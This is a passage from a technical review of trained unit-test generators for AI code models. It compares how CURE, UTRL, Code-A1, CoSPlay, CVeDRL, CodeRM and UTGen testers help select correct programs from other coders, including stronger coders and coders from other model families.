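| CodeForces | 35.1% | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Mean | 66.2% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

ReasonFlux-Coder-4B scored higher on every benchmark when it chose among 16 of its own programs than when it chose among GPT-4o-mini's or GPT-4.1-mini's. A single program from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B beat GPT-4o-mini's best-of-16 score on every benchmark, by an average of 11 points, and came close to GPT-4.1-mini's. So a user who already runs this model to write tests would get better answers by using it to write the programs too.

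Because GPT models wrote the programs, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's selection scores can't have come only from its own good programs. But this setup doesn't fully separate testing ability from programming ability, because working out the correct output for an input takes some of the same abilities as solving the task. A model that understands the task better should therefore also write better tests.

The gain was also smaller for the stronger coder. GPT-4o-mini was about 21 points behind the tester in average one-program accuracy, and using the tester's tests instead of its own to choose among its programs raised accuracy by 5.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini was about 6 points behind and gained 1.8. Two coders are too few to establish a trend, but there is no reason here to expect the same benefit for a coder that is better than the tester.

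### UTRL and four other coders

Lee and colleagues tried transfer with more coders, using the tester from UTRL, their method for training a tester and a coder against each other. The UTRL tester is prompted to target different corner cases and writes 12 tests in one response, whereas CURE's tester writes each test in a separate response.

The reward also applies to the whole set of tests. In each training step, the coder writes eight programs for a task, and the system discards as invalid any test that the reference solution fails. The main part of the reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. The rest is the number of valid tests divided by 12 or the number of tests in the set, whichever is larger.

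Lee and colleagues illustrate the main part of the reward with six programs and five tests, three of which are valid. Four programs fail at least one valid test, so this part is 4/6, or 0.67. With the settings they used in training, the other part would be 3/12, or 0.25. Weighting the two parts by 0.85 and 0.15 gives a total of about 0.60. A second test that catches the same four programs adds nothing to the main part, so this part of the reward favors varied tests.

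Lee and colleagues used 15,249 tasks from TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems, and started both the tester and the coder from Qwen3-4B. They trained the tester, trained the coder to pass its tests, and then trained the tester again on the improved coder's programs.

The evaluation used 945 other TACO tasks, with 32 programs sampled per task from each of four coders. These were Qwen3-4B (the model that the partner coder had started from), Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o. The selected program counted as correct only if it passed all the ground-truth tests, about 200 per task.

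Lee and colleagues ran the same evaluation with ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, a co-trained model from CURE. For a fairer comparison, they also used UTRL to train a 7B tester from the same base model on the same 4,500 CodeContests tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Coder | One program | Best of 32, CURE 7B tester | Best of 32, UTRL 7B tester | Best of 32, UTRL 4B tester | Best of 32, ground-truth tests |
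|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 14.2 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.7 | 12.7 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 | |

The one-program figures come from subtracting the reported gains from the selected programs' accuracy. The figures for Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o are doubtful, because other rows of the same published table imply 8.0% and 10.7%, which are the figures for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o's gain with the 4B UTRL tester could therefore be anything from 6.0 to 10.2 points. The published ground-truth results for Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o are also identical to those for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They look like copying errors, so those two cells are blank.

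The 4B tester raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by 6.9 and 6.3 points, about half the gains from ground-truth tests (13.1 and 13.7). The tester's gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since 6 points on 945 tasks is nearly 60 tasks. The GPT experiment in CURE has no comparison with ground-truth tests, so it doesn't show how many correct programs the tester failed to select.

Unlike the CURE experiment, UTRL also includes a coder somewhat stronger than the model that became the tester. Qwen3-14B solved 10.7% of the tasks with one program, compared with roughly 7% to 8% for Qwen3-4B, and the tester still helped. But the gap is small, and both models belong to the same family.

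The second round of training offers some evidence on whether a tester specialises in its partner's mistakes. The share of programs the tester caught fell from 0.63 to 0.37 when it was tried on the improved coder, then rose to 0.45 with further training. After this round, the tester also chose better programs from all four coders in the evaluation, with gains of 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.1 for Qwen3-8B, 1.4 for Qwen3-14B and 0.8 for GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B gained the least, although it would be expected to gain the most if the tester had mainly learned to catch its partner's mistakes.

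### A CURE tester in another group's experiment

The results for ReasonFlux-Coder-7B are a useful check on CURE because a different group produced them. The tester improved every coder's results, but the gains were small where the baselines were reliable. It added 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for Qwen3-14B, about a seventh of what the ground-truth tests added.

These figures are compatible with the larger gains that Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. ReasonFlux-Coder-7B writes much less accurate tests than ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, despite its larger size. Wang and colleagues found that 57.7% of its tests on LiveCodeBench were correct, against 86.8% for the 4B model. The TACO evaluation was also harder, with one-program accuracies around 10% or lower. Lee and colleagues were also comparing CURE with their own method, though they used CURE's prompt and sampled 16 tests, as CURE does.

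The CURE tester seems to fall short more in picking a correct program than in ranking programs overall. Lee and colleagues pooled the 128 programs that the four coders wrote for each task and compared the generated tests' scores with the ground-truth scores using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. The 7B testers had similar correlations, 0.576 for CURE and 0.593 for UTRL. But when choosing among Qwen3-8B's programs, the UTRL tester picked a correct one for 14.1% of tasks, compared with 9.7% for the CURE tester.

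A tester can rank a whole pool fairly well by separating very poor programs from decent ones. To choose the best program, it also has to separate a correct program from one that fails on a few unusual inputs. Lee and colleagues give a similar explanation for why some testers they trained by imitation were better at ranking programs while others were better at selecting the best one. UTRL's reward for the whole set of tests may help with selection, since it rewards the tester for catching programs that its other tests miss.

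### When a borrowed tester is worth using

Transfer is most useful when the coder can't be changed. A company may have approved only one provider, or the coder may be able to use a private library that wasn't in the tester's training data. Sometimes the candidate programs already exist and nobody wants to generate new ones. In these cases, the tester is worth running if its tests improve the choice among candidates enough, even when it could have written better programs itself. Its tests substantially improved the choice among GPT-4o-mini's programs.

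Reusing the test generator with other coders is more efficient when a team compares several coders on the same tasks, or repeatedly tests new versions of one coder, because the team can generate the tests once and keep them.

The effect on waiting time is less clear. A black-box tester can write all 16 tests in parallel while the coder is still writing programs, but the user has to wait for the slowest test. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's long reasoning would probably take longer than a short program from GPT-4o-mini, though this is a guess because Wang and colleagues report token counts rather than waiting times. There is no such delay if the tests are written before the request arrives.

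Developers who can retrain the coder have an alternative to selection. Lee and colleagues report that after training, UTRL's partner coder, also a Qwen3-4B model, solved 14.1% of the TACO tasks with one program per task. The original Qwen3-4B needed 32 programs per task and the trained tester to reach 14.2%. Training takes more compute at the start, but afterwards the coder needs only one program per task and no tester. Developers usually can't retrain a model this way if it is available only through an API, as GPT-4o is, so selection is the more practical way to use the tester with such a model.

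## How much of the benefit comes from co-training

A co-trained unit-test generator can help select better programs from another model for reasons that have little to do with co-training. Even rough tests help somewhat, and the generator may already have been good at writing tests before co-training. To measure what co-training added, researchers need to select from the same programs using tests the generator wrote before and after co-training, then compare the results.

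### Code-A1's exchange of coders and testers

*Code-A1* reports a comparison of this kind for its 3B models. The researchers paired the coder from before and after co-training with the tester from before and after. For each task, the coder wrote 16 programs and the tester wrote 16 sets of tests from the task description alone. The researchers then selected the program that passed the most distinct tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add stricter ground-truth tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and BigCodeBench contains Python tasks that use various libraries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

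| Coder | Tester | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | none (one program) | 77.63 | 63.12 | 41.78 | 60.84 |
| untrained | untrained | 82.32 | 70.63 | 42.45 | 65.13 |
| untrained | co-trained | 82.93 | 70.90 | 43.63 | 65.82 |
| co-trained | none (one program) | 83.52 | 69.07 | 45.85 | 66.15 |
| co-trained | untrained | 84.76 | 71.69 | 45.91 | 67.45 |
| co-trained | co-trained | 85.37 | 71.96 | 46.09 | 67.81 |

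With the untrained coder, selection by the co-trained tester raises the mean by 4.98 points. Selection by the untrained tester raises it by 4.29 points, so the tester's training accounts for 0.69 points, or 14% of the gain. With the co-trained coder, the tester's training accounts for 0.36 of the 1.66 points gained, or 22%.

Even these small shares are uncertain. The selection scores on HumanEval+ correspond to 135, 136, 139 and 140 of its 164 tasks, so replacing the untrained tester with the co-trained one gained one task for each coder. It also gained one task for each coder on MBPP+, which has 378 tasks. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140, the untrained coder gained about 13 tasks and the co-trained coder about two. *Code-A1* concludes that high-quality adversarial tests are essential for telling a stronger coder's programs apart, but the table offers little support for this, since the untrained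 tester provides most of the gain for the stronger coder too.

Some of the 0.69 points may not come from co-training, because the researchers first fine-tuned the tester on example tests to teach it the format. Training the coder made a much bigger difference. A single program from the co-trained coder scores higher on average than the best of 16 from the untrained coder, no matter which tester picks it.

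The tester did improve by other measures. On UnLeakedTestBench, *Code-A1* scores a tester by multiplying the share of its tests that are correct by the share of planted bugs they catch. With five tests, the 3B tester's score rose from 8.9% to 15.3%.

Selection likely improved so little partly because there were so many tests. If each set contained five tests, as in training, the tester wrote 80 for each task. About 20% of the untrained tester's tests on UnLeakedTestBench were correct, which would be 16 of the 80, less any duplicates. According to the theorem in CURE, enough tests can make up for a small margin if the margin is positive. Losing access to the candidate programs may also have hurt the co-trained tester's performance.

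### The untrained model behind ReasonFlux-Coder-4B

The 5.5 points that GPT-4o-mini gained from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests could come from co-training or from having a capable reasoning model write the tests. The natural control is Qwen3-4B, the model ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was trained from.

Wang and colleagues compared ReasonFlux-Coder-4B with Qwen3-4B as a control, and ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was the better tester. They published the results as curves and didn't state the size of its lead. The two testers were the same size and generated the same number of tests, but Qwen3-4B had the advantage of using about 50% more tokens per test.

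The main results in CURE give a rough idea of how much co-training might add. Each model chose among 16 of its own programs using its own tests. The next table shows the selection gain, which is the best-of-16 score minus the one-program score, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Correct tests, before | Correct tests, after | Selection gain, before | Selection gain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
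| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 27.3% | 60.0% | 6.3 points | 11.3 points |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-14B | 40.2% | 82.9% | 9.4 points | 11.7 points |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 52.4% | 78.5% | 5.6 points | 5.9 points |

Co-training nearly doubled the gain from using generated tests to select programs for the 7B model but barely changed it for the 4B model, even though the 4B model's test accuracy rose by 26 points. This evidence is indirect because co-training changed the programs as well as the tests, and a better coder leaves fewer mistakes for selection to correct. Still, Wang and colleagues tried only the 4B model with GPT coders, and much of its value as a tester may come from its base model, Qwen3-4B, rather than from co-training.

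An evaluation in *Code-A1* also supports this. On its combined score for correct tests and caught bugs, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B reached 21.3%, ahead of the 14B model (17.1%) and the 7B model (11.0%). The paper attributes the 4B model's lead to the long reasoning it inherited from its base model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was not co-trained, scored 14.7%, more than ReasonFlux-Coder-7B. But this benchmark uses Python function calls, while CURE trained its testers on plain-text input and output, so the change of format may have lowered their scores.

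### Several testers on the same programs

*CoSPlay* (May 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what co-training adds. It compares tests written by different models, using each model's tests to choose among programs that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for 1,345 tasks from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces.

| Tester | Correct tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| none (one program) | | 19.0% |
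| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.4% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 54.9% | 31.0% |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-14B | 82.4% | 33.6% |

The coder's own tests add 3.1 points to the accuracy of a single program. Using tests from ReasonFlux-Coder-7B instead, which started from the same model, adds another 8.9. Co-training accounts for about three quarters of the total gain of 12.0 points. The 8.9 points are roughly 120 tasks, far too many to attribute to chance. Between the two 14B testers, co-training adds 4.5 points. Both comparisons hold the tester's size and starting model fixed.

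Replacing the untrained 7B model with the untrained 14B model as the tester adds 7.0 points, which is most of the gain from co-training the 7B model. A developer who can run a larger tester may therefore not need a co-trained one. This comparison is also an easy case of transfer for ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, because the coder it judges is the model it was trained from.

Co-training contributes much more here than in the *Code-A1* exchange, probably in good part because the untrained 7B tester is so weak. The margin is zero when test accuracy equals p00 / (1 − p01 + p00), a threshold that *CoSPlay* also derives. With the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured (p01 = 0.365 and p00 = 0.091), the threshold is 12.5%. The untrained 7B tester's accuracy is barely higher, at 14.6%, so its margin is only about 0.015. The margin would be about 0.14 at the untrained 14B model's accuracy and about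 0.31 at ReasonFlux-Coder-7B's.

These margins are only illustrative, because the error rates come from a different experiment and vary between testers. Wang and colleagues also found higher accuracies for the untrained 7B model, between 19% and 29% on the same four benchmarks. But the model's selection scores were similar in the two papers, so the size of the gain from co-training doesn't depend much on which accuracy is right.

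### Better tests without training

*CoSPlay*'s main contribution is a way to improve the tests while a model is in use, without further training or ground-truth tests. The model first lists possible approaches to the task and how each could go wrong. It then writes 16 programs based on these approaches, along with test inputs, half of them random and half aimed at likely mistakes. The model works out the answer to each input four times, and the system keeps the input only if at least three answers agree. This continues until the system has 16 tests.

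Up to five rounds of revision follow, each with four steps:

- The system replaces programs that fail every test.
- It replaces the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass, on the suspicion that the test and those programs share an error.
- It finds the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass, and asks the model to repair the programs that fail it.
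- It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails.

If several programs tie for the highest score at the end, the system runs them on new inputs and chooses from the largest group with matching outputs.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full procedure raised best-of-16 accuracy from 22.1% to 33.2%. This is effectively the same as the 32.9% that ReasonFlux-Coder-7B scored with its own programs and tests, since the difference is about four tasks out of 1,345. Applying the procedure to ReasonFlux-Coder-7B itself raised its score by 5.7 points to 38.6%.

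The results on fixed programs suggest that co-trained testers lose most of their advantage when every model uses the procedure. Without the tie-breaking step, selecting among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs with the untrained 7B model's improved tests gave a correct program for 31.3% of tasks, compared with 33.0% for ReasonFlux-Coder-7B's improved tests. The procedure thus cut the advantage of co-training from 8.9 points to 1.7 for the 7B models, and from 4.5 points to zero for the 14B models. ReasonFlux-Coder-7B's higher final score comes more from its programs than its tests, since the procedure raised the average accuracy of a single program from 22.5% to 27.7%.

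Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for tests more carefully. On samples of 200 tasks, having the untrained 7B model first list approaches and likely mistakes, without the agreement check or rounds of revision, raised its test accuracy from 12.5% to 37.2% and selection accuracy from 26.5% to 33.7%. Co-training may therefore look more valuable when it is compared with an untrained tester that has a simple prompt.

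In these results, test accuracy also only loosely predicts how well tests select programs. After the full procedure, 78.3% of the untrained 7B model's tests were correct, compared with 54.9% of ReasonFlux-Coder-7B's ordinary tests. Yet the two sets were almost equally good at choosing among the same programs (31.3% and 31.0%). The agreement check probably favours easy inputs, which faulty programs are more likely to handle correctly. *CoSPlay* acknowledges that the check can discard useful tests aimed at likely mistakes, because their answers are harder for the model to work out.

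The comparison with ReasonFlux-Coder-7B uses models of the same size but not the same amount of compute. *CoSPlay* needs at least 64 attempts at test answers to assemble its first 16 tests, whereas ReasonFlux-Coder-7B writes 16 tests in 16 responses. *CoSPlay* does report comparisons at similar token budgets, but only with other methods that use extra compute at inference. Even in those comparisons, simple sampling sometimes does better. On LiveBench, choosing among 256 programs from the 14B model beat the full procedure. CURE requires initial training on 4,500 tasks with ground-truth tests, but a developer with many tasks does that training only once, while *CoSPlay* needs extra compute for every task.

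### Training a tester without a partner

Another alternative is to train only the tester. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, did this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a seventh as many parameters as ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. They used reinforcement learning on more than 50,000 programming questions with solutions that they treat as correct.

The tester is a white-box one. In training, it reads a task and a correct program, then writes a set of Python tests. It earns 1 point for valid format, or loses 1 for invalid format. If the format is valid, the result of running the tests adds a second part:

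| Result on the correct program | Second part of the reward |
|---|---|
| tests crash | −2 |
| an expected output is wrong | −1 − (1 − D) |
| all tests pass | coverage score × (1 + D) |

D measures the program's complexity, from 0 to 1. The coverage score is (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1), where α is a positive constant and c is the share of the program's branches (the alternative paths created by instructions such as "if") that the tests run. Covering the obvious branches adds little to the score, while reaching the last few adds much more.

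Suppose D is 0.5 and α is 2. Correct tests that cover every branch earn 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points, while correct tests that cover half the branches earn about 1.4. A wrong expected output scores −0.5, and a crash scores −1.

This reward does not depend on catching wrong programs. The tester learns to predict what correct code does and to exercise all of it, without training on a partner's mistakes. When the tester is given a faulty program in use, it may predict that program's wrong output, and the test would then contain the same error as the code. Shi and colleagues say that their tests filter out incorrect code but are less able to establish that a solution is correct.

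They used the tester to select programs from four coders on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 168 LiveCodeBench tasks. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved across the three benchmarks.

| Coder | Random choice | Untrained Qwen3-0.6B | CVeDRL-0.6B | Untrained Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 38.1 | 39.8 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 59.0 |
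| GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 66.7 |

Averaged over the four coders, selection with CVeDRL-0.6B adds 7.4 points, while selection with the untrained model of the same size adds only 1.5. Training therefore accounts for 5.9 points, or about 80% of the gain. As in the 7B comparison in *CoSPlay*, training improves a weak tester a great deal. Qwen3-32B, which is more than 50 times larger than CVeDRL-0.6B and had no special training, did almost as well. So did CodeRM-8B, which, like CVeDRL-0.6B, was trained without a partner coder.

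GPT-4o-mini improved by 5.6 points over a random choice on MBPP+. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B improved the same coder by 6.0 points over a single program on the original MBPP. The two experiments used different ground-truth tests and selection settings, so the figures can't be used to rank the testers, but they don't suggest that a large gain requires co-training.

The number of tests also matters. With Llama3-8B on HumanEval+, Shi and colleagues found that CVeDRL-0.6B was well ahead of two other testers when each supplied five tests, but all three performed similarly with 100. This fits the suggestion that the many tests in the *Code-A1* exchange hid some of the benefit of training. With GPT-4o-mini on MBPP+, however, CVeDRL-0.6B stayed ahead at every number of tests.

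Shi and colleagues also claim that inference is more than 20 times faster than with CodeRM-8B. They calculate that figure by dividing tokens generated per second by the number of parameters, which favours small models. The measured time per step fell from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds, making the tester about 2.7 times faster. An 8B version of CVeDRL, the same size as CodeRM-8B, took 1.00 second. The 8B version's tests were also correct much more often than CodeRM-8B's, but the paper doesn't report how well it selects programs.

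### Whether the coder has to learn too

Most of these experiments compare a trained tester with an untrained one. They show the value of training the tester, but not whether its partner coder had to learn at the same time. To find out, researchers would need to train two testers from the same model for the same number of steps, one with a coder that keeps learning and one with a fixed coder.

Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, training only the coding role, and found that the model's tests did not become more accurate even though its coding improved. Improving the tests therefore seems to require practice at writing them. But the researchers did not try training only the testing role.

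UTRL's second round of training, which used programs from the improved coder, comes closest to the missing experiment. It accounted for 1.1 of the 6.9 points that the finished tester added for Qwen3-8B, and 1.4 of the 6.3 points for Qwen3-14B. So at most about a fifth of the benefit came from the coder's improvement. The share could be lower, because the second round also gave the tester more training, and the same amount on the original coder's programs might have helped as much.

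## Stronger coders and coders from other model families

When ReasonFlux-Coder-4B judged programs from the GPT models, the coder's strength and family both changed. These changes raise different problems, because a stronger coder probably leaves subtler bugs, while a coder from another family may make different mistakes from the tester's own.

Co-trained testers provide only limited evidence on how a coder's strength affects its gains. GPT-4.1-mini gained less than GPT-4o-mini in CURE, and the better coder gained less in *Code-A1*. More detailed evidence comes from testers that weren't co-trained with a coder.

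### One tester and four coders

Ma and colleagues used CodeRM-8B with four coders of very different strengths. To train it, they had Llama3.1-70B write tests for programming questions with known solutions. They kept tests that the known solution passed and that wrong programs from a less capable model failed, then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on those tests. In the evaluation, each coder wrote 100 programs per task, and CodeRM-8B wrote 100 tests. The last column of the table shows the gain divided by the share of tasks that a single program failed.

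| Benchmark | Coder | One program | Gain from CodeRM-8B | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama3-8B | 53.58% | 18.43 points | 40% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 67.83% | 10.18 | 32% |
| | Llama3-70B | 73.74% | 4.95 | 19% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 82.96% | 3.42 | 20% |
| MBPP+ | Llama3-8B | 49.20% | 17.51 | 34% |
| | Llama3-70B | 69.33% | 3.11 | 10% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 70.53% | 5.43 | 18% |
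| | GPT-4o-mini | 71.59% | 3.61 | 13% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama3-8B | 11.98% | 3.23 | 4% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 20.55% | 1.21 | 2% |
| | Llama3-70B | 25.30% | 2.43 | 3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 34.83% | 4.37 | 7% |

On HumanEval+, the gain falls steadily as the coder gets stronger. On MBPP+, Llama3-8B gains far more than the other three coders, whose gains don't follow their order of strength. On LiveCodeBench, the strongest coder gains the most, but its 4.37-point gain is only about seven of the 168 tasks.

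In CURE's experiments with GPT coders, the tester was always the better programmer. In these results, the tester Llama3.1-8B is almost certainly a weaker coder than GPT-4o-mini, given its size and age, though Ma and colleagues give no coding score for it. So a tester can apparently help a coder that is better at programming than it is, at least when the tester can read the candidate programs.

### Why a stronger coder gains less

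Part of the explanation is that selection has less room to improve results. It can help only on tasks for which the coder writes both correct and incorrect programs. If the coder writes 100 programs per task and each has a 95% chance of being correct, perfect selection adds 5 points. If the chance is 2%, at least one program will be correct 87% of the time, so perfect selection adds 85 points. If the chance is 0.01%, there is almost never a correct program to find, and perfect selection adds only 1 point. The possible gain therefore depends on the tasks as well as the coder, which may be why GPT-4o-mini gained most on the hardest benchmark.

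The decline on HumanEval+ also appears with other ways of selecting programs, so a weakness peculiar to CodeRM-8B can't explain it. Between Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the gain from CodeT's method fell from 11.72 to 2.34 points, and the gain from an ordinary reward model that scores each program fell from 8.62 to 0.54. With the untrained Llama3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as CodeRM-8B, the gain fell from 18.46 to 2.49.

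But the share of failures that CodeRM-8B removed on HumanEval+ also halved, from 40% to 20%. This drop may still reflect limited room for improvement, because the calculation treats 100% as the best possible score. Some tasks have no correct program among the 100 candidates, and they may make up a larger part of a strong coder's failures. A better maximum would be the score from selecting with ground-truth tests, but Ma and colleagues don't report it.

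By that measure, Lee and colleagues' UTRL tester did slightly better with Qwen3-8B (53% of the available gain) than with the stronger Qwen3-14B (46%), but the two coders are also close in strength.

### Subtler bugs

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that subtle bugs are harder to catch. Its method, UTGen, trains a white-box tester. UTGen has the model corrupt a correct program, then searches for an input on which the two versions give different outputs. The model then learns to write that input, with the correct output, when it sees the corrupted program.

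The testers were evaluated on faulty programs that six models from several families wrote for MBPP+ tasks. The ordinary set contains 325 programs, which pass 24% of the ground-truth tests on average. The subtle set contains 170 programs that each pass between 50% and 95% of these tests, and 75% on average. In the table, a test "exposes the bug" if its input makes the faulty program give a wrong output, whether or not the tester predicted the correct output.

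| Tester | Faulty programs | Exposes the bug | Right expected output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 7B, task only | ordinary | 55.3% | 52.3% | 30.4% |
| | subtle | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5 32B, task only | ordinary | 54.6% | 50.2% | 34.9% |
| | subtle | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| UTGen 7B, reads the program | ordinary | 65.5% | 48.6% | 32.8% |
| | subtle | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
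| UTGen 32B, reads the program | ordinary | 70.4% | 50.9% | 40.6% |
| | subtle | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

All four testers wrote fewer useful tests for the subtle bugs. Expected outputs were more accurate in three of the four cases, so the drop came mainly from inputs that missed the bug. These misses raised the margin's false acceptance term, while its test accuracy term mostly did not fall.

Less accurate tests could still be another reason for smaller gains. The two sets cover different tasks, and the tasks with nearly correct programs may be easier to understand. But a strong coder should fail mostly on difficult tasks, where the tester is also more likely to get the answer wrong. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests, for example, were much less accurate on CodeForces than on LiveCodeBench.

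Still, Ma and colleagues found that adding more tests helped most on the hardest problems, both for Llama3-8B and for the much stronger Llama3.1-70B. They excluded problems that the coder never solved and divided the rest into five groups by difficulty.

Larger models don't seem to find subtle bugs more often when they can't read the program. The untrained 7B and 32B models exposed the subtle bugs about a quarter of the time when they saw only the task, as did GPT-4o (23.9%) and DeepSeek-V3 (24.3%). The programs fail a ground-truth test at roughly the same rate. A black-box tester presumably has to try varied inputs, which may not reach the bug. Co-training might improve its choice of inputs, but Prasad and colleagues did not evaluate a co-trained tester.

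### The limits of adding more tests

If each correct test has a 25% chance of exposing a bug, 16 independent tests will expose it 99% of the time. But tests from one model tend to resemble each other. To account for this, *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind CodeRM-8B) treats n tests with average correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

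If the correlation ρ is 0.2, for example, 16 tests are equivalent to only four independent tests and expose the bug 68% of the time. As the number of tests n grows, the equivalent number of independent tests approaches 1/ρ, or five, so even thousands of tests would expose the bug only about 76% of the time. The formula is an approximation, but the researchers found the same levelling off when they ran randomly generated inputs on wrong programs. Catching subtle bugs may therefore require tests that are more varied as well as more numerous.

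The ground-truth tests used to measure these gains can miss bugs too. The same group took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming website with its own tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. A benchmark may therefore count a strong coder's subtly wrong programs as correct, which makes it difficult to tell whether a tester helped.

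A failed test is also weaker evidence that a program is wrong when the coder is stronger. Suppose a tester accepts 80% of correct programs and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If half the coder's programs are correct, 20% of the rejected programs will be correct. If 90% of the coder's programs are correct, 69% of the rejected ones will be. The tester can still help rank several candidates, but a developer should be much less willing to discard a strong coder's only program because it was rejected.

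### Stronger coders with stronger testers

A developer could also improve the tester along with the coder. UTGen gives some idea of the effect, because Prasad and colleagues always trained the tester from the same model that wrote or repaired the programs.

For best-of-10 selection, the tester read each of the 10 programs and wrote three tests for it, and every program was run on the combined set of tests. On HumanEval+, UTGen raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 54.4% to 65.1% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 81.6% to 88.0%. The stronger coder gained fewer points (6.3 compared with 10.7), but selection eliminated a larger share of its failures (34% compared with 23%). On MBPP+, selection eliminated about 15% and 13% of failures, respectively.

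CodeRM-8B stayed the same while the coders changed, and the share of failures it removed on HumanEval+ fell as the coders got stronger. This contrast with UTGen would be expected if a fixed tester falls behind as coders improve. But this experiment tried UTGen with only two coders, and the stronger coder's gain on HumanEval+ was about 10 of 158 tasks.

UTGen can also be used for debugging. Its tester writes tests for a faulty program, the coder attempts a repair after seeing a failed test, and the system keeps the repair only if the program passes more tests than before. To make the expected outputs more reliable, the tester works out each one eight times and uses the most common result. The table gives the percentage of subtly buggy programs that were correct after up to three rounds of debugging.

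| Model in both roles | No tests | Untrained, task only | Untrained, reads the program | UTGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5% | 17.1% | 24.1% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.9% | 22.9% | 40.6% | 45.3% |

Training the tester added about 5 points for both the smaller and the larger coder. The 32B model's repairs were worse with black-box tests than with no tests. Prasad and colleagues did not pair the 7B tester with the 32B coder, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small trained tester can help a much larger coder find and fix its mistakes.

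None of these experiments, or those with the CURE and UTRL testers, used a coder released in 2026. GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, is among the strongest coders they paired with another model's tester. Current frontier models have little room for improvement on benchmarks like HumanEval+, and the experiments didn't measure how much another model's tester would help them on harder tasks.

### Shared mistakes within a model family

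Models in the same family often share training data, and developers may train one on another's outputs. The models can therefore learn to misread a task in the same way, like the coder and tester in the earlier example that both ignored repeated numbers.

An unrelated tester may be less likely to repeat the coder's mistake, which would lower shared error (p00). But it may also be less accurate, and accuracy often matters more. For a tester with 70% accuracy and false acceptance of 0.365, as in CURE's comparison, lowering shared error from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the margin from 0.35 to 0.41. Keeping shared error at 0.3 and raising accuracy to 76% would also raise the margin to 0.41. Shared error matters even less for an accurate tester, because it affects the margin only when a test is wrong.

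Research outside programming partly shows how often unrelated models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

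On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even after allowing for these similarities. On the second leaderboard, accuracy had a much larger effect than sharing a developer. If the same is true of code, choosing a tester from another family will provide less protection as models improve.

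However, multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because they offer only a few wrong answers, while faulty calculations can produce many different outputs. Unlike a model answering a leaderboard question, a tester can also choose an input it finds easy.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, with each judge treating its own answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly related ones, because the judge and the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had gotten wrong themselves. A tester would make the same kind of error if it failed a strong coder's correct program because of a mistake in its own test.

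### Evidence from code

In code, the clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from comparing models with people. The TCGBench study, which also estimated the effect of correlated tests, found that errors in model-written programs clustered closely, while human errors varied much more. Tests based mainly on model-generated data also missed bugs in human programs far more often than bugs in model-written ones. TCGBench contains 1,840 competition problems, averaging about 37 wrong human submissions each. When models wrote 50 tests per problem from the task description, the tests often caught fewer than 60% of these submissions.

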